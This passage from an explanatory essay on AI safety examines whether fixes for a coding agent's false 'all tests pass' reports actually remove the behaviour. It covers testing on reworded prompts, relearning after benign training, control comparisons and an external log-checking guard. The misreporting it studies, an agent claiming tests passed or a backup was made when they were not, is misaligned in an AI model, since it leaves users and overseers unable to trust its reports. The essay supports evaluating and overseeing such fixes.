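The same gap between familiar and unfamiliar prompts could mislead the engineer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her fix cuts false reports from 10% to 0.5% on the prompts known from the incident, but only to 7% on reworded ones. If known prompts make up a fifth of use, the overall rate is

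0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 7% = 5.7%.

She would announce a 95% reduction, but the reduction users saw would be 43%. In 10,000 uses there would be about 570 false reports instead of the 50 she expected.

A small test could have warned her. With 50 reworded prompts, she has a 97% chance of seeing at least one false report if the true rate is 7%, but only a 22% chance if it really is 0.5%. The rewording has to vary the right things, however. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, models trained with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" behaved well without a system prompt but became misaligned when told to be truth-seeking, an instruction few testers would have thought to try.

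Activations may help to find such prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought back more of a suppressed behaviour when their activations were closer to those of the original training context. Similarity in activations predicted this effect better than similarity in text. The engineer could therefore write several hundred variations and test those whose activations are closest to the incident's, without needing to know what any feature means.

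She can also train a copy of the fixed agent on harmless data and see whether the false reports return. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models that have supposedly unlearned something tend to recover it after such training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible reason. Unlearning may make the unwanted kind of answer less likely without changing what the model says when it does give one, so later training would only have to make that kind of answer likely again.

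Both tests need a control. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers stopped training some models before misalignment emerged. Adversarial prompts brought out some misalignment in these models, but at rates comparable to those of models trained on secure code. Without that comparison, early stopping would have looked less effective than it was. If the engineer has a version of the agent that never had the problem, she should run her tests on it too.

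She should also measure more than the rate of false test reports. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that models with similar overall misalignment rates can misbehave in very different ways. An agent that stops falsely claiming that tests passed might start leaving tests out of its summaries.

### When a wrong explanation is good enough

An operator can still have good reason to use a fix whose explanation is wrong. ROME reliably changes facts even when causal tracing places them in layers other than the ones it edits. When Wang and Veitch edited randomly chosen heads, the model became about as truthful as it did when training was not restricted to particular heads. Someone who only wanted truthful answers to that kind of question would have lost little by believing that those heads were special.

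The coding agent may not need a fix inside the network. The company could add a program that reads the logs and blocks the sentence "all tests pass" unless a test run has finished successfully. This would work whether or not the five claims are true. If the program caught 95% of the false reports that remained in the earlier example, a false report would still reach the user in about 0.3% of uses. It would not block other false statements, such as a claim to have backed up a database. To know whether those are likely, the engineer needs to know why the agent misreported its tests.

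Accepting an unexplained fix is reasonable when failures are easy to notice and undo, and when tests have shown that the fix works on reworded prompts without making the model worse at other tasks. The operator should repeat the tests after every update to the model, because even harmless training can bring back a suppressed behaviour. Accepting the fix is much harder to justify if a single failure could do serious harm, if users will search for wordings that defeat the fix, or if customers can retrain the model themselves.

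The evidence for these failures comes from laboratory experiments, which show how a fix can leave the cause in place but not how often this happens with fixes that companies deploy after incidents. A company that relies on such a fix can still describe it accurately by stating how much the agent's false reports fell, and on which prompts, without claiming to have removed its tendency to deceive.
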